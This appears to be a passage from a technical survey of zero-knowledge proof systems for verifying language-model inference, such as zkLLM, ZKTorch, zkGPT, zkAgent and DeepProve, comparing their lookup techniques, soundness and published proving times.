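In this basic form, the prover must also commit to A, which is as long as the list and consists of full-sized field elements even when the list holds only small integers. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) removes that commitment. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, keeping numerators and denominators separate, and proves the additions with the GKR protocol. Beyond the list itself, the prover commits only to the counts. The arithmetic rises from about 19 to 43 multiplications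 per value, but an elliptic-curve commitment to one value takes as much computation as several hundred multiplications. From these operation counts, Papini and Haböck expected at least a tenfold gain with elliptic curves and a two- to tenfold gain with hash-based schemes. For small tables, *Logup* (Soukhanov, 2025) also removes the commitment to a function's outputs, so the prover commits to the inputs but to no other list of that length.

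Table size is the other limit. A table of every input in a 61-bit field would have 2⁶¹ rows. Hao and colleagues split each number into digits of 5 to 12 bits, so no table needs more than 4,096 rows. They compare two numbers digit by digit from the left. For common functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and GELU, their method ran 50 to 179 times faster than Mystique. Qu and colleagues use a lookup argument called Lasso to do the splitting. It replaces one structured table with several small ones. To look up m values in a table of n rows, its prover commits to about 3cm + c·n^(1/c) field elements, where c is a whole number above 1 that the designer chooses. With c = 2, for range checks against a table of 2³² rows, the prover commits to about six field elements per value, plus 131,072 for the table.

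### zkLLM and its lookups for tensors

*zkLLM*, presented at the security conference CCS in 2024, was the first proof system designed specifically for language models. Its lookup argument, tlookup, applies logUp to tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks process. Each fraction in tlookup is independent of the others, so a GPU can compute them in parallel, whereas earlier lookup arguments handled values largely in sequence. The prover's time and memory grow in proportion to the size of the tensor, provided the table is no larger than the tensor. tlookup uses the basic form of logUp, in which the prover commits to both A and B.

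The system keeps its lookup tables small by splitting numbers into parts, as it does for ReLU. After a matrix multiplication, each number Z carries an extra scale factor γ, which the model divides out before applying ReLU. The prover writes Z = γZ′ + R, looks up R in a table of γ possible remainders, and looks up Z′ together with the final output in a table of B pairs. If γ and B are both 2¹⁶, the two tables have 131,072 rows in total, whereas a single table covering every Z would have 4.3 billion.

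Normalisation uses one lookup to scale its input down and another for the reciprocal square root. GELU and SwiGLU depend on the sigmoid function, which is a softmax over two scores, z and 0, so the prover can handle them with the method it uses for attention.

### How zkAttn splits the exponent

For a row of attention scores z₁, …, zₙ, and leaving out scale factors, softmax gives

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

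Every output depends on the whole row, which can have 2,048 scores, so no table could list all possible inputs. zkAttn, the part of *zkLLM* that proves attention, starts by removing the division. The prover computes

ẑ = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and subtracts it from every score, after which softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ − ẑ). For the scores 2, 1 and 0, ẑ is about 2.41. The shifted scores are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and their exponentials are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1.

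The prover shows that the outputs in each row add up to 1, rather than proving that it calculated the logarithm correctly. This is enough because increasing the shift makes every exponential smaller, so only one shift gives the right total.

After the shift, every exponent is zero or negative, and the prover splits it into digits. In decimal, for example,

exp(−2.41) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.135 × 0.670 × 0.990 ≈ 0.090.

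Three tables of ten rows each cover every exponent from 0.00 to −9.99, while a single table would need 1,000 rows. For each score, the prover shows that the digits add up to the exponent, that each digit and its exponential appear together in the right table, and that the product of the exponentials is the output.

The actual system uses 16-bit digits. Two multiplications leave the scores with a scale of 2⁶⁴, and five digits cover their range. Each table has 65,536 rows, whereas a single table for the whole range would have 2⁸⁰. Splitting the scores into bits would require supplying 80 values per score instead of five.

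The three lowest digits together change the exponent by less than 2⁻¹⁶, so the prover treats their exponentials as 1 and proves only that the digits are in range. The tables for the other two digits cover exponents up to 2¹⁶ in steps of 2⁻¹⁶. The published protocol still has the prover commit to about 16 values for every score: the score, five digits, two partial exponentials, the output, and one fraction for each of seven lookups. The later form of logUp would remove the seven fractions, which take the most work to commit to.

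### The rounding error

Each table must store whole numbers, so its entries are exponentials multiplied by a scale factor and rounded. The product of all the tables' scale factors is θ, the scale of the final output. Suppose θ is 10,000 and there are two tables, each with a scale factor of 100. The entries for exp(−2) and exp(−0.4) are then 14 and 67. Their product is 938, or 0.0938 after division by θ, while the correct value of exp(−2.4) is 0.0907.

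If k tables hold rounded exponentials and a row has n scores, the total error over the row is at most on the order of

k · (n/θ)^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 2, as in the experiments, θ must grow eightfold to halve this bound, and doubling the row length raises the bound by about 26%. Using fewer tables lowers the error but requires larger tables. In the experiments, the absolute errors in a row added up to about 0.01, which *zkLLM* compares to the rounding error of 16-bit floating-point numbers.

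Because of this error, an honest prover's rows don't add up to exactly 1, and the verifier must accept any total within the error bound. The prover chooses the shift, so a dishonest prover could scale a whole row of attention weights up or down by roughly 1% and still pass. Soundness here means each row is within a narrow band around the correct row.

Other systems subtract the row's largest score instead of ẑ. *ZKTorch* (2025) does this to keep every exponential within the range of its table, but it must then also prove a maximum and a division. *NanoZK* (2026) stores the exponential at 1,024 points between −8 and 0 and interpolates linearly between them, with an error of at most 0.000025. It treats any score below −8 as −8, which gives that score about 0.0003 times the weight of the largest. This is harmless in a short row, and *NanoZK* takes the maximum over at most 256 scores. In a row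 of 2,048, the clipped scores could together have 0.69 times the weight of the largest score. Splitting the exponent into digits avoids this problem, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving that a model was trained correctly, still does so. It combines all the attention heads of a layer into one argument so that they share tables.

### Measurements up to 13 billion parameters

The *zkLLM* prover is written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs, and the experiments used 12 CPU cores and one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. The models came from Meta's openly available OPT and LLaMA-2 families. Every input was a 2,048-token sample from C4, a collection of web text.

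| Model | Commitment time (s) | Commitment size (MB) | Prover time (s) | Proof size (kB) | Verification time (s) | Memory (GB) | Prover seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 | 0.996 | 73.9 | 141 | 0.342 | 1.88 | 0.036 |
| OPT-350M | 33.1 | 1.67 | 111 | 144 | 0.593 | 2.38 | 0.054 |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 | 3.32 | 221 | 147 | 0.899 | 3.71 | 0.108 |
| OPT-2.7B | 273 | 4.58 | 352 | 152 | 1.41 | 6.60 | 0.172 |
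| OPT-6.7B | 654 | 7.22 | 548 | 157 | 2.08 | 15.0 | 0.268 |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 | 10.1 | 713 | 160 | 3.71 | 22.9 | 0.348 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 531 | 7.97 | 620 | 183 | 2.36 | 15.5 | 0.303 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 986 | 11.0 | 803 | 188 | 3.95 | 23.1 | 0.392 |

The largest OPT model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Commitment time grows by almost exactly the same factor, but prover time grows less than ten times. Larger tensors keep the GPU busier, and much of the prover's work depends on the number of intermediate values, which grows more slowly than the number of weights. In separate tests of zkAttn on one layer, sequence length affected proving time far more than model size did.

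Converting the models from floating point to the integers used in the proof barely changed their predictions. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 26.56 to 26.65 for the smallest model and from 6.520 to 6.528 for LLaMA-2-13B.

On the same hardware, zkLLM was about 50 times faster than the first system to prove GPT-2 inference. The older system ran out of memory above 1.5 billion parameters, so its times for larger models are estimates. Later work disputes whether zkLLM's proofs cover every part of inference, so its 803 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B is best treated as a 2024 baseline that may understate the time a full proof takes.

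### What 0.39 seconds per token means

Dividing 803 seconds by 2,048 tokens gives 0.39 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-13B. This is an average over a sequence that the prover has in full and processes in one pass, as in prefill. Proving each token separately would take much longer per token, because the tokens would no longer share the work on the weight matrices. The average also doesn't apply to longer sequences, since the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length.

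The figure excludes the commitment to the weights, which took 986 seconds and so was slower than the proof. At the same speed, each new commitment to a 32-billion-parameter policy like INTELLECT-2's would take about 40 minutes of A100 time.

The 0.39-second figure also doesn't measure proving overhead, which is the ratio of proving time to the time taken to run the model. Prefill over 2,048 tokens takes a 13-billion-parameter model about 57 trillion arithmetic operations. An A100 running at half its peak speed would finish in about 0.36 seconds, so the proof takes over 2,000 times as long. Decoding the same tokens one at a time, with no other rollouts in the batch, would take the GPU at least 34 seconds just to read the weights, so the proof would take at most about 24 times as long as decoding. The overhead would be higher with the batched decoding that workers normally use.

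## What do compilers that turn any model into a proof circuit gain and lose?

Researchers designed zkLLM's protocols by hand for one kind of transformer, and the system can't prove an image classifier's output. A compiler automates this work by turning a file that describes a model into a circuit, a set of equations that a general proof system can handle. A new model therefore needs little or no new cryptography. But a compiler can miss shortcuts that a person would find, and an error in its translation can let false proofs pass.

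### From model file to proof

PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual software for building neural networks, can export a model as a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and softmax. ONNX is a common file format for these graphs. A compiler typically goes from graph to proof in six steps:

1. It quantises the model to integers.
2. It simplifies the graph. An ONNX file can express GELU as eight separate operations, for example, and *ZKTorch* replaces them with a single lookup. Such rewrites made whole models up to 4.8 times faster to prove.
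3. It translates each operation into constraints, equations that hold only if the operation's result is right.
4. It chooses a layout, which fixes where each value and constraint sits in the circuit.
5. It generates a proving key and a verification key, which encode the circuit for the two parties.
6. For each input, the prover runs the integer model, fills in the circuit's values and makes the proof.

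Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) found in *ZKML* that the choice of constraints alone could change proving time 24-fold. Their compiler, also called ZKML, produces circuits for halo2, a general proof system. A halo2 circuit is a grid of field elements. A constraint can require that a polynomial in the cells of one row equals zero, that two cells hold the same value, or that some cells in a row appear together in a lookup table. To prove a dot product, the compiler puts both vectors in a row with the claimed result z and requires z − Σxᵢyᵢ = 0. For a large matrix product, it can build Freivalds' check into the circuit instead of every multiplication.

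The best layout depends on the whole model. Suppose a grid has about a million rows of arithmetic and needs one ReLU on a 16-bit number. A lookup table would add three columns to the entire grid, while splitting the number into bits with the existing constraints would add only 32 rows. With 262,144 ReLUs, bit-splitting would add over eight million rows, so the table is better. The number of rows must also be a power of two, so one extra row can nearly double the proving time. ZKML's optimiser estimates the proving time of each candidate layout instead of measuring it. It chose a layout for GPT-2 in about three minutes, whereas Chen and colleagues estimate that timing every candidate would have taken 12 days.

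This automation lets the compilers handle many kinds of model. ZKML handles language models, image classifiers, image generators and a recommender from Twitter. ZKTorch supports 61 operations, enough for every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices. A trainer benefits less from this flexibility, because a policy usually keeps the same architecture throughout a training run while its weights change thousands of times. New weights don't require new keys if the circuit treats weights as data. But one of ZKTorch's methods for matrix multiplication processes a fixed weight matrix during setup, so a trainer using it would have to repeat that step after every update.

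ZKML also requires fixed-length inputs and can't compile variable-length loops, whereas rollouts end at different points. A trainer would have to pad them or compile circuits for several lengths. Chen and colleagues don't formally prove that the circuit matches the model. If a compiler omitted the range check on a remainder, for instance, a worker could prove that 11 divided by 4 is 28, as in the earlier example modulo 101.

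### The first general compilers

The largest model that ZKML could prove with 1 TB of memory was a distilled GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. The proof took 3,652 seconds on a cloud machine with 128 virtual processors, and checking it took 19 seconds. Chen and colleagues don't say how many tokens the proof covers. They list 189 million arithmetic operations for the model, roughly what a model of that size needs for one token. However, ZKTorch quotes 159 seconds per token for ZKML alongside 3,601 seconds for a GPT-2 proof, and doesn't explain the difference.

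EZKL, another early compiler, reads ONNX files and targets PLONK, the family of proof systems that includes halo2. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) quotes EZKL's published benchmark for nanoGPT, a toy language model with about 250,000 parameters. Generating the keys took 404 seconds, and the proof took another 237. ZKTorch quotes 966 seconds for a version with a million parameters. Both proofs took about a millisecond per parameter. At that rate, a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 80 days, if a machine with enough memory existed.

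Jolt Atlas, a newer system built around lookup arguments, proved the smaller nanoGPT in 14 seconds on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, after half a second of key generation. That is roughly 17 times faster than EZKL, but the two timings come from separate benchmarks. EZKL is also an unreliable baseline, because *NanoZK* gives it two different proving times for the same kind of component at the same width, 19 seconds on one machine and 89 seconds on a faster one.

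### Folding many proofs into one

ZKTorch, from the same research group as ZKML, breaks the model into basic blocks, such as an addition, a lookup or a matrix product, instead of putting the whole model into one grid. Each kind of block has its own small protocol. A large model can have up to 100,000 blocks, and sending a separate proof for each would make the total proof very large, so ZKTorch folds most of the proofs together, a technique called accumulation.

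Suppose one proof claims that ab = c and another that a′b′ = c′. A random number γ combines them into a + γa′, b + γb′ and c + γc′. If the claims were additions, the combined values would satisfy the same equation as the originals. Multiplication leaves cross terms, so the scheme uses a looser equation,

ab = μc + e,

in which an ordinary proof has μ = 1 and e = 0. The prover must commit to the cross terms before it learns γ.

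For the claims 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, with γ = 10, the combined values are a = 42, b = 53, c = 206, μ = 11 and e = −40. These satisfy the combined equation, since 42 × 53 = 11 × 206 − 40. If the second claim were 4 × 5 = 21, the two sides would differ by 100, and the prover could hide the difference only by guessing γ in advance. Earlier accumulation schemes fold in one proof at a time, whereas ZKTorch folds pairs of proofs in parallel, then folds pairs of the results, which made proving up to six times faster.

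ZKTorch took 599 seconds to prove GPT-2 inference, and ZKML took 3,601 seconds on the same machine. ZKTorch also proved one token of LLaMA-2-7B in 2,646 seconds, on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 TB of memory. That proof is 23 MB, and checking it took 100 seconds. The same server could run the model on one token in well under a second, so the proof would be useless to a trainer that has the weights, because rerunning the model would be faster than checking the proof.

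By May 2026, the group had a newer prover that took 1.5 seconds per GPT-2 token. Its compiler expresses many linear operations as a single kind of constraint. Its lookups for exponentials use the structure of the table to avoid processing every row. The prover also proves tokens in batches. It is much faster than ZKTorch, but it is impossible to tell how much of the speedup comes from better cryptography without knowing the hardware and batch size.

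### An 8-billion-parameter model on one core

Polyhedra, a company that develops proof systems, built zkPyTorch to compile unmodified PyTorch models for its prover, Expander, which uses the GKR protocol. According to Polyhedra's paper *zkPyTorch*, the compiler quantises the model to integers and replaces non-linear operations with table lookups. Polyhedra reports that proving inference for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 takes about 150 seconds per token on a single processor core.

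If ZKTorch kept all 64 threads busy, it used about 169,000 thread-seconds for one token of a slightly smaller model, over a thousand times as much. This comparison is weak because, as noze's review of published figures, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, points out, the zkPyTorch research paper describes no experimental set-up. We therefore don't know how much text preceded the token or whether several tokens shared a proof.

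Sharing one proof among several tokens could change the figure considerably. On a 3 GHz core, 150 seconds is 450 billion clock cycles, or about 56 for each weight. If most of that work is done once per weight, adding tokens to the same proof would take little extra work. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes such batch proofs for Google's Gemma 3.

### Proofs about proofs

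Besides folding, a prover can combine small proofs by recursion. A verifier's checks are themselves a computation, so the prover can express them as a circuit and prove that two earlier proofs both passed. It repeats this, merging proofs in pairs until one remains. Each step needs only enough memory for one small circuit, many machines can work on the pieces at once, and the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

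The checks involve elliptic-curve arithmetic modulo one prime, but the circuit works modulo another, which would normally make recursion very slow. The usual remedy is a pair of curves in which each curve's arithmetic is modulo the prime that the other curve's circuits use. A circuit on either curve can then efficiently check proofs made on the other.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applied this method to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The system, ZK-DeepSeek, uses a PLONK-type prover called Kimchi and a recursion framework called Pickles. Converting the model to integers of up to 64 bits increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. Wang timed only individual components, not the whole model, using a desktop processor and a 24-token input.

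The embedding step, which turns tokens into rows of numbers, shows how much time recursion adds. The prover made 768 small proofs at 2.44 seconds each, or 1,874 seconds in all. The whole step took 4,823 seconds, so merging the proofs took about 60% of the time. Proofs at every level are 32 to 36 kB, and checking the final one took a third of a second.

One matrix multiplication in the attention part of a layer took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days. About 95% of that time went into 64 proofs that tie the matrix's 3.7 million weights to the public commitment. At the same speed, the machine would need over 1,000 years to process all 671 billion weights once. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

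Wang also proposes reusing the weight proofs for later inputs. A policy in training would need new weight proofs after every update. Reuse also raises a security problem, because each weight proof depends on a random number z, as in Freivalds' check, and reusing the proof means reusing z. A prover that knows z before it fixes its output can choose a false output that passes the check.

### Proving one layer at a time

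NanoZK makes a separate halo2 proof for each layer and sends all the proofs without merging them. The prover publishes a commitment to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next. Each layer's proof shows that the committed weights turn the numbers in one commitment into those in the next. Neighbouring layers share a commitment, so the proofs form a chain. Memory use falls roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and machines can prove all the layers at once. On a single processor, though, parallel proving was only 2.66 times as fast as proving the layers one by one, because the tasks competed for the same cache.

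The total proof size grows with the number of layers, unlike that of a recursive proof. For the 12 layers of GPT-2, it would be about 83 kB. Verification is slow for such a small proof. At width 256, the verifier took 3.4 seconds for the attention part of one layer, or 41 seconds for 12 layers in sequence.

NanoZK's measurements stop well short of a full language model:

| Component | Width | Proving time (s) | Status |
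|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 128 | 92.9 | measured on a CPU |
| Attention | 256 | 184.3 | measured on a CPU |
| Full layer | 128 | 94.2 | measured on a CPU |
| Feed-forward part | 768 | 6.3 | measured on a CPU |
| Attention | 768 | 25 | projected for a GPU |
| Full layer | 768 | 68 | projected for a GPU |

GPT-2 has a width of 768, so no complete GPT-2 layer was proved. An earlier version of *NanoZK* reported a proving time of 43 seconds "on GPT-2 scale transformers", but the later version shows that this covers only setup and proof for one feed-forward part.

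The projections assume that a GPU speeds up the main elliptic-curve operation 15 to 30 times, but in NanoZK's own test a consumer GPU was at best about twice as fast as a 32-thread processor. Even the assumed speed-up doesn't give the projected times. NanoZK assumes that attention time grows with the square of the width, so 184 seconds at width 256 would become about 1,660 seconds at width 768. A 15-fold speed-up would reduce that to 111 seconds for attention alone.

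The feed-forward measurement is also doubtful. Proving time stayed at about 6.3 seconds from width 64 to width 768, although the number of weights grew 144-fold. NanoZK attributes this to the circuit's fixed size of 131,072 rows, some of which smaller models leave empty. But a feed-forward part of width 768 has 4.7 million weights, or 36 per row, so the proof may not cover all of its multiplications.

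### Why checking some layers is weaker

Splitting a proof by layer barely weakens it if the verifier checks every layer, because the total soundness error is the sum of the layers' tiny errors. For 12 layers, NanoZK puts the total near 10⁻³⁷. Checking only some layers saves time but leaves the rest unverified. If the verifier picks 3 of 12 layers at random, it has only a 25% chance of catching a false step in a single layer. If a worker cheats this way every time, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 94% over ten independent checks.

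A single false layer can change the output. A worker could run the real model up to the last layer and then substitute numbers that produce a token of its choice. Sampling is better at catching a worker that runs a smaller model to save compute, because most or all of its layers will fail the check.

The verifier must choose the layers after the prover has committed to all the intermediate numbers, or the prover can cheat in the layers that will go unchecked. This undermines NanoZK's suggestion to check the layers that affect the output most, because a prover that knows which layers those are also knows which ones it can falsify without being caught. In GPT-2, the most sensitive half of the layers accounts for 65% of the total sensitivity, against 54% for a random half. *Seal, Then Sample* bases its whole design on random selection after commitment and tests it in a single run on a 70-billion-parameter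 model.

### What the timings allow

Only the two GPT-2 timings from the ZKTorch experiments use the same model and the same machine. The other rows give an idea of scale, but they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Model or part | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time (s) | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2 | 64-thread server | not stated | 3,601 | yes, with the next row |
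| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | same server | not stated | 599 | yes, with the row above |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | same server | 1 | 2,646 | no, different model |
| ZKTorch's successor | GPT-2 | not stated | batch of unstated size | 1.5 per token | no, hardware unknown |
| EZKL | nanoGPT, 0.25M parameters | not stated | not stated | 237 | no, hardware unknown |
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 0.25M parameters | M3 laptop | not stated | 14 | no, different hardware |
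| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | one CPU core | not stated | 150 per token | no, set-up unknown |
| ZK-DeepSeek | one matrix product | desktop CPU | 24 | 204,138 | no, one component |
| NanoZK | one layer, width 128 | server CPU | not stated | 94.2 | no, one small layer |

Compilers look slowest when compared with zkLLM, which proved 2,048 tokens of LLaMA-2-7B in 620 seconds, less than a quarter of the time the compiler ZKTorch took to prove a single token. zkLLM ran on a GPU and ZKTorch on a CPU, but the number of tokens probably explains more of the gap, because zkLLM spread its work on the weights over all 2,048. A compiler could do the same.

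## How can one proof cover a whole generated sequence?

A prover that waits until a rollout is finished can prove every token in a single pass, even though the model generated them one at a time. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on ways to check inference with less computation, repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from LLaMA-2-13B with zkLLM would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. The estimate assumes that the prover must work one token at a time, so it multiplies the times for one zkLLM proof and one weight commitment by 2,000. But that one proof already covered 2,048 tokens, and the weights need only one commitment.

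### Checking a finished sequence

The prover starts with the finished text, so it can run the model over all the tokens at once, as in prefill. It then proves, at each position, that the next token in the text is the one the model would have chosen. This works because attention uses a causal mask, which limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions, so later tokens don't change its scores.

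Suppose the prompt is the single token "Count", and the worker returns four tokens: "one", "two", "three" and an end marker. The model has a vocabulary of five tokens and always picks the one with the highest score. A single pass gives these scores:

| Position | Token read | Score of "Count" | Score of "one" | Score of "two" | Score of "three" | Score of end marker | Next token in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
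| 1 | "Count" | 0 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | "one" |
| 2 | "one" | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | "two" |
| 3 | "two" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | "three" |
| 4 | "three" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | end marker |

The pass reads four tokens and skips the end marker, because nothing follows it. Solberg explains that, in general, a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens need one pass over P + G − 1 positions, with a token choice to check at each of the last G positions.

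To prove a choice, the prover subtracts every other token's score from the chosen token's score and shows that no result is negative. In *Sable*, the token that comes first in the vocabulary wins a tie, so the prover subtracts an extra 1 when it compares the chosen token with an earlier one. At position 3, "three" and the end marker both score 7, and "three" wins because it comes first. A worker that ended the answer there would have to show that 7 − 7 − 1 is not negative, but it equals −1. If the worker wrote "two" again instead of "three", the difference would be 2 − 7 = −5. Changing later tokens would not help, because the scores at position 3 don't depend on them. A real vocabulary is much larger. Qwen2.5-32B's has 152,064 entries, so each generated token needs about that many comparisons.

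If the model samples its tokens, the prover instead shows that a random number selects the token. At position 1, for example, the five tokens might have whole-number weights of 0, 90, 6, 3 and 1. The token "one" has weight 90 and occupies 0 to 89 on a scale from 0 to 99. A random number of 0.43 corresponds to 43 on that scale, so it selects "one".

Solberg's statement also includes a stopping rule. Only the last token may be a stop token, and it must be one unless the answer has reached its maximum length. Without this rule, "one", "two" would pass as a complete answer, because every token in it is correct.

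Together, these checks cover the whole generation. The first shows that "one" follows from the prompt, the second that "two" follows from the prompt and "one", and so on. Four separate proofs would cover 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 positions, because each would have to include all the text before the token it checks. With a 100-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, separate proofs would cover 599,500 positions, about 545 times as many as the 1,099 in a single pass.

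A machine that serves a model avoids repeating this work by storing the attention values of earlier tokens. A proof that did the same would also have to show that the machine read those stored values correctly. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), proving generation as it happens either makes the circuit grow with the square of the sequence length or requires computationally intensive proofs of memory access. Proving the whole sequence after it has been generated avoids both problems.

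The worker still has to decode the rollout, and its decoding must match the proved pass exactly. Floating-point rounding, which can vary even with the batch size, may change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, and a different token changes the context for every token after it. An honest worker therefore has to generate with the same integer model that the proof covers, or it may be unable to prove its own text.

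Such a proof shows that the text is consistent with the model, but not how the worker produced it. The worker could draft tokens with a small model, run the policy over the draft, and keep only the tokens the policy would have chosen. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) treats this as legitimate as long as every final token follows the sampling rule. This doesn't harm the trainer, because the policy would have produced the same rollout.

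### zkGPT and its faster range checks

zkGPT, from the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, proves one pass of GPT-2. The matrix sizes in the paper imply an input of 32 tokens. Qu and colleagues found that range checks for rounding took up most of the prover's time, and they removed many of them with a technique called constraint fusion, which merges neighbouring rounding steps.

Suppose a model divides 10 by 4 and rounds 2.5 to 3, then divides by 2 and rounds 1.5 to 2. Fusion combines the divisions, dividing 10 by 8 and rounding 1.25 to 1, so it needs one range check instead of two. The result is also closer to the exact value, and Qu and colleagues show that fusion never increases the rounding error. They don't fuse across an exponential, because the prover looks it up in a table that needs whole-number inputs. Fusion removed almost 30% of the rounding steps in attention and almost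 half of those in GELU and normalisation. The time for lookups fell from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds.

The second technique, circuit squeeze, relies on the prover already knowing every intermediate value. GKR proofs go layer by layer, and GPT-2 gives a deep circuit with little work in each layer, so processor threads spend much of their time waiting. zkGPT commits to its rounded values in advance, so each check can read its inputs from those commitments without waiting for the previous check. The prover can therefore place many checks side by side in a shallow, wide circuit. It also stacks matrix multiplications so that one sum-check covers several. This cut the time for the layer-by-layer sum-checks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds.

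With both techniques, the proof took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core Xeon with 32 threads, down from 52.3 seconds without them. The proof is 101 KB and takes 0.35 seconds to check. Over 32 tokens, the proving time averages 0.68 seconds per token. Qu and colleagues also ran zkLLM on GPT-2 with an A100 GPU, which took 15.8 seconds. They argue that zkGPT uses its hardware better, because the GPU's peak speed is about 30 times that of their CPU. However, the GPU's peak of 312 trillion operations per second applies to low-precision matrix multiplication, and these provers mostly do other kinds of computation.

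### zkAgent and whole transcripts

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extended the single pass to agents, which alternate between writing text and calling tools such as a code interpreter. One forward pass covers the whole transcript of prompts, model text and tool replies. The model didn't write the tool replies, so they need separate evidence. zkAgent attaches either a proof that the reply came from a particular server over an encrypted connection or a proof that a program ran correctly. A coding-assistant session took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check.

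Quantisation can break a proof of this kind. If a model sets its rounding scale from the largest number anywhere in the sequence, a large value at position 4 would change the rounding at position 1, even though the causal mask stops position 1 from reading position 4. The single pass would then no longer match token-by-token decoding. zkAgent prevents this by deriving the scales from the weights alone. Sable gives each token's row of numbers its own scale, which later tokens can't affect.

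zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to prove a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, or about 205 seconds for the whole transcript. Wang and colleagues report that this is 767 times faster than zkGPT. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT. A later version of *zkAgent* gives 0.30 seconds per token, according to Xia and colleagues.

These ratios mostly reflect the number of proofs. If zkGPT makes a new proof for each of 512 tokens, its proofs cover 131,328 positions in total, about 256 times as many as the single pass. That leaves a factor of about three for everything else, including the extra computation for longer attention and any improvement in the prover. Checking zkGPT's 512 proofs takes 4,361 seconds, or 8.5 seconds each. zkAgent checks one proof about 20 times faster than that, and the other factor of 512 comes from having only one proof to check.

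### DeepProve's rates and what they leave out

DeepProve, from Lagrange Labs, combines sum-check with lookups and also proves a finished sequence in one pass. According to Lagrange, earlier runs covered 10 tokens, and the system later proved full 1,024-token GPT-2 sequences on the same hardware. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 86 for Gemma 3 (270 million). Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

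The two rates are peak figures from the faster of two CPU machines, one with an EPYC 9254 server processor and the other with a Ryzen 9 desktop processor. The reported Gemma 3 rate is 64 tokens per minute for a 512-token input on a 24-core server. The README for Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* lists lower rates for a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory, so the README may describe an older version.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time per token (s) | Checking time (s) | Proof size |
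|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 | 16-core Xeon | 0.68 | 0.35 | 101 KB |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | Xeon server | 0.40, later 0.30 | 0.42 | not stated |
| DeepProve, paper | GPT-2 | not stated | two CPU machines | 0.34–0.47 | 1–3.7 | not stated |
| DeepProve, README | GPT-2 | 512 | 24-core server | 0.89 | 1.3 | 10.7 MiB |
| DeepProve, README | Gemma 3 | 512 | 24-core server | 2.2 | 4.3 | 27 MiB |

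Xia and colleagues reran the 512-token Gemma 3 test on 24 threads and got 57.1 tokens per minute, or 89% of the reported 64. At that rate, the proof would take about 540 seconds, but the whole run took 1,615 seconds. The prover spent 67% of that time running the quantised model to produce the intermediate values, before its proving timer started. The published rate therefore seems to leave out this step. With it included, the rerun's rate was 19 tokens per minute.

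DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens per minute when it spreads the work over several machines. Spreading the work shortens the wait and reduces the memory each machine needs, but doesn't reduce the total processor time per token.

The GPU runs by Xia and colleagues also test whether proving generated text takes about as long as proving a prompt. A 64-token prompt with 512 generated tokens took 1,319 seconds, and a 1,024-token prompt with no generation took 1,278. Without the time spent running the model, the figures are roughly 1,080 and 1,230 seconds. The first sequence has only 576 tokens, but the proofs are almost the same size, at 18.14 and 18.13 MB, probably because the prover pads sequences to the next power of two. If so, a rollout just over 512 tokens takes nearly as long to prove as one of 1,024 tokens.

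### Is DeepProve the first end-to-end system?

Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to verify full inference efficiently. They describe zkGPT as a "partial implementation for a single token" and say zkLLM covers only "specific components of the inference pipeline", such as softmax.

It is fair to call zkGPT's proof partial. Its public input is the output of the embedding step, so the proof doesn't show that the embeddings match the tokens in the prompt. Its constraints cover matrix multiplication, attention, GELU and normalisation, but not the choice of the next token. The missing embedding step matters little for a trainer, because anyone with the weights can look up the embeddings.

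"Single token" is a less accurate description, because zkGPT already applies the causal mask and so computes the correct internal values at all 32 positions in one pass. With an output check at each position, the same pass could cover 32 token choices. How these tokens are counted affects DeepProve's claim to be 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. At 174 tokens per minute, DeepProve is 63 times faster than zkGPT if each 21.8-second proof counts as one token, but only twice as fast if it counts as 32. The second figure somewhat favors zkGPT, because it leaves out the extra time zkGPT would need to prove the output layer and the token choices.

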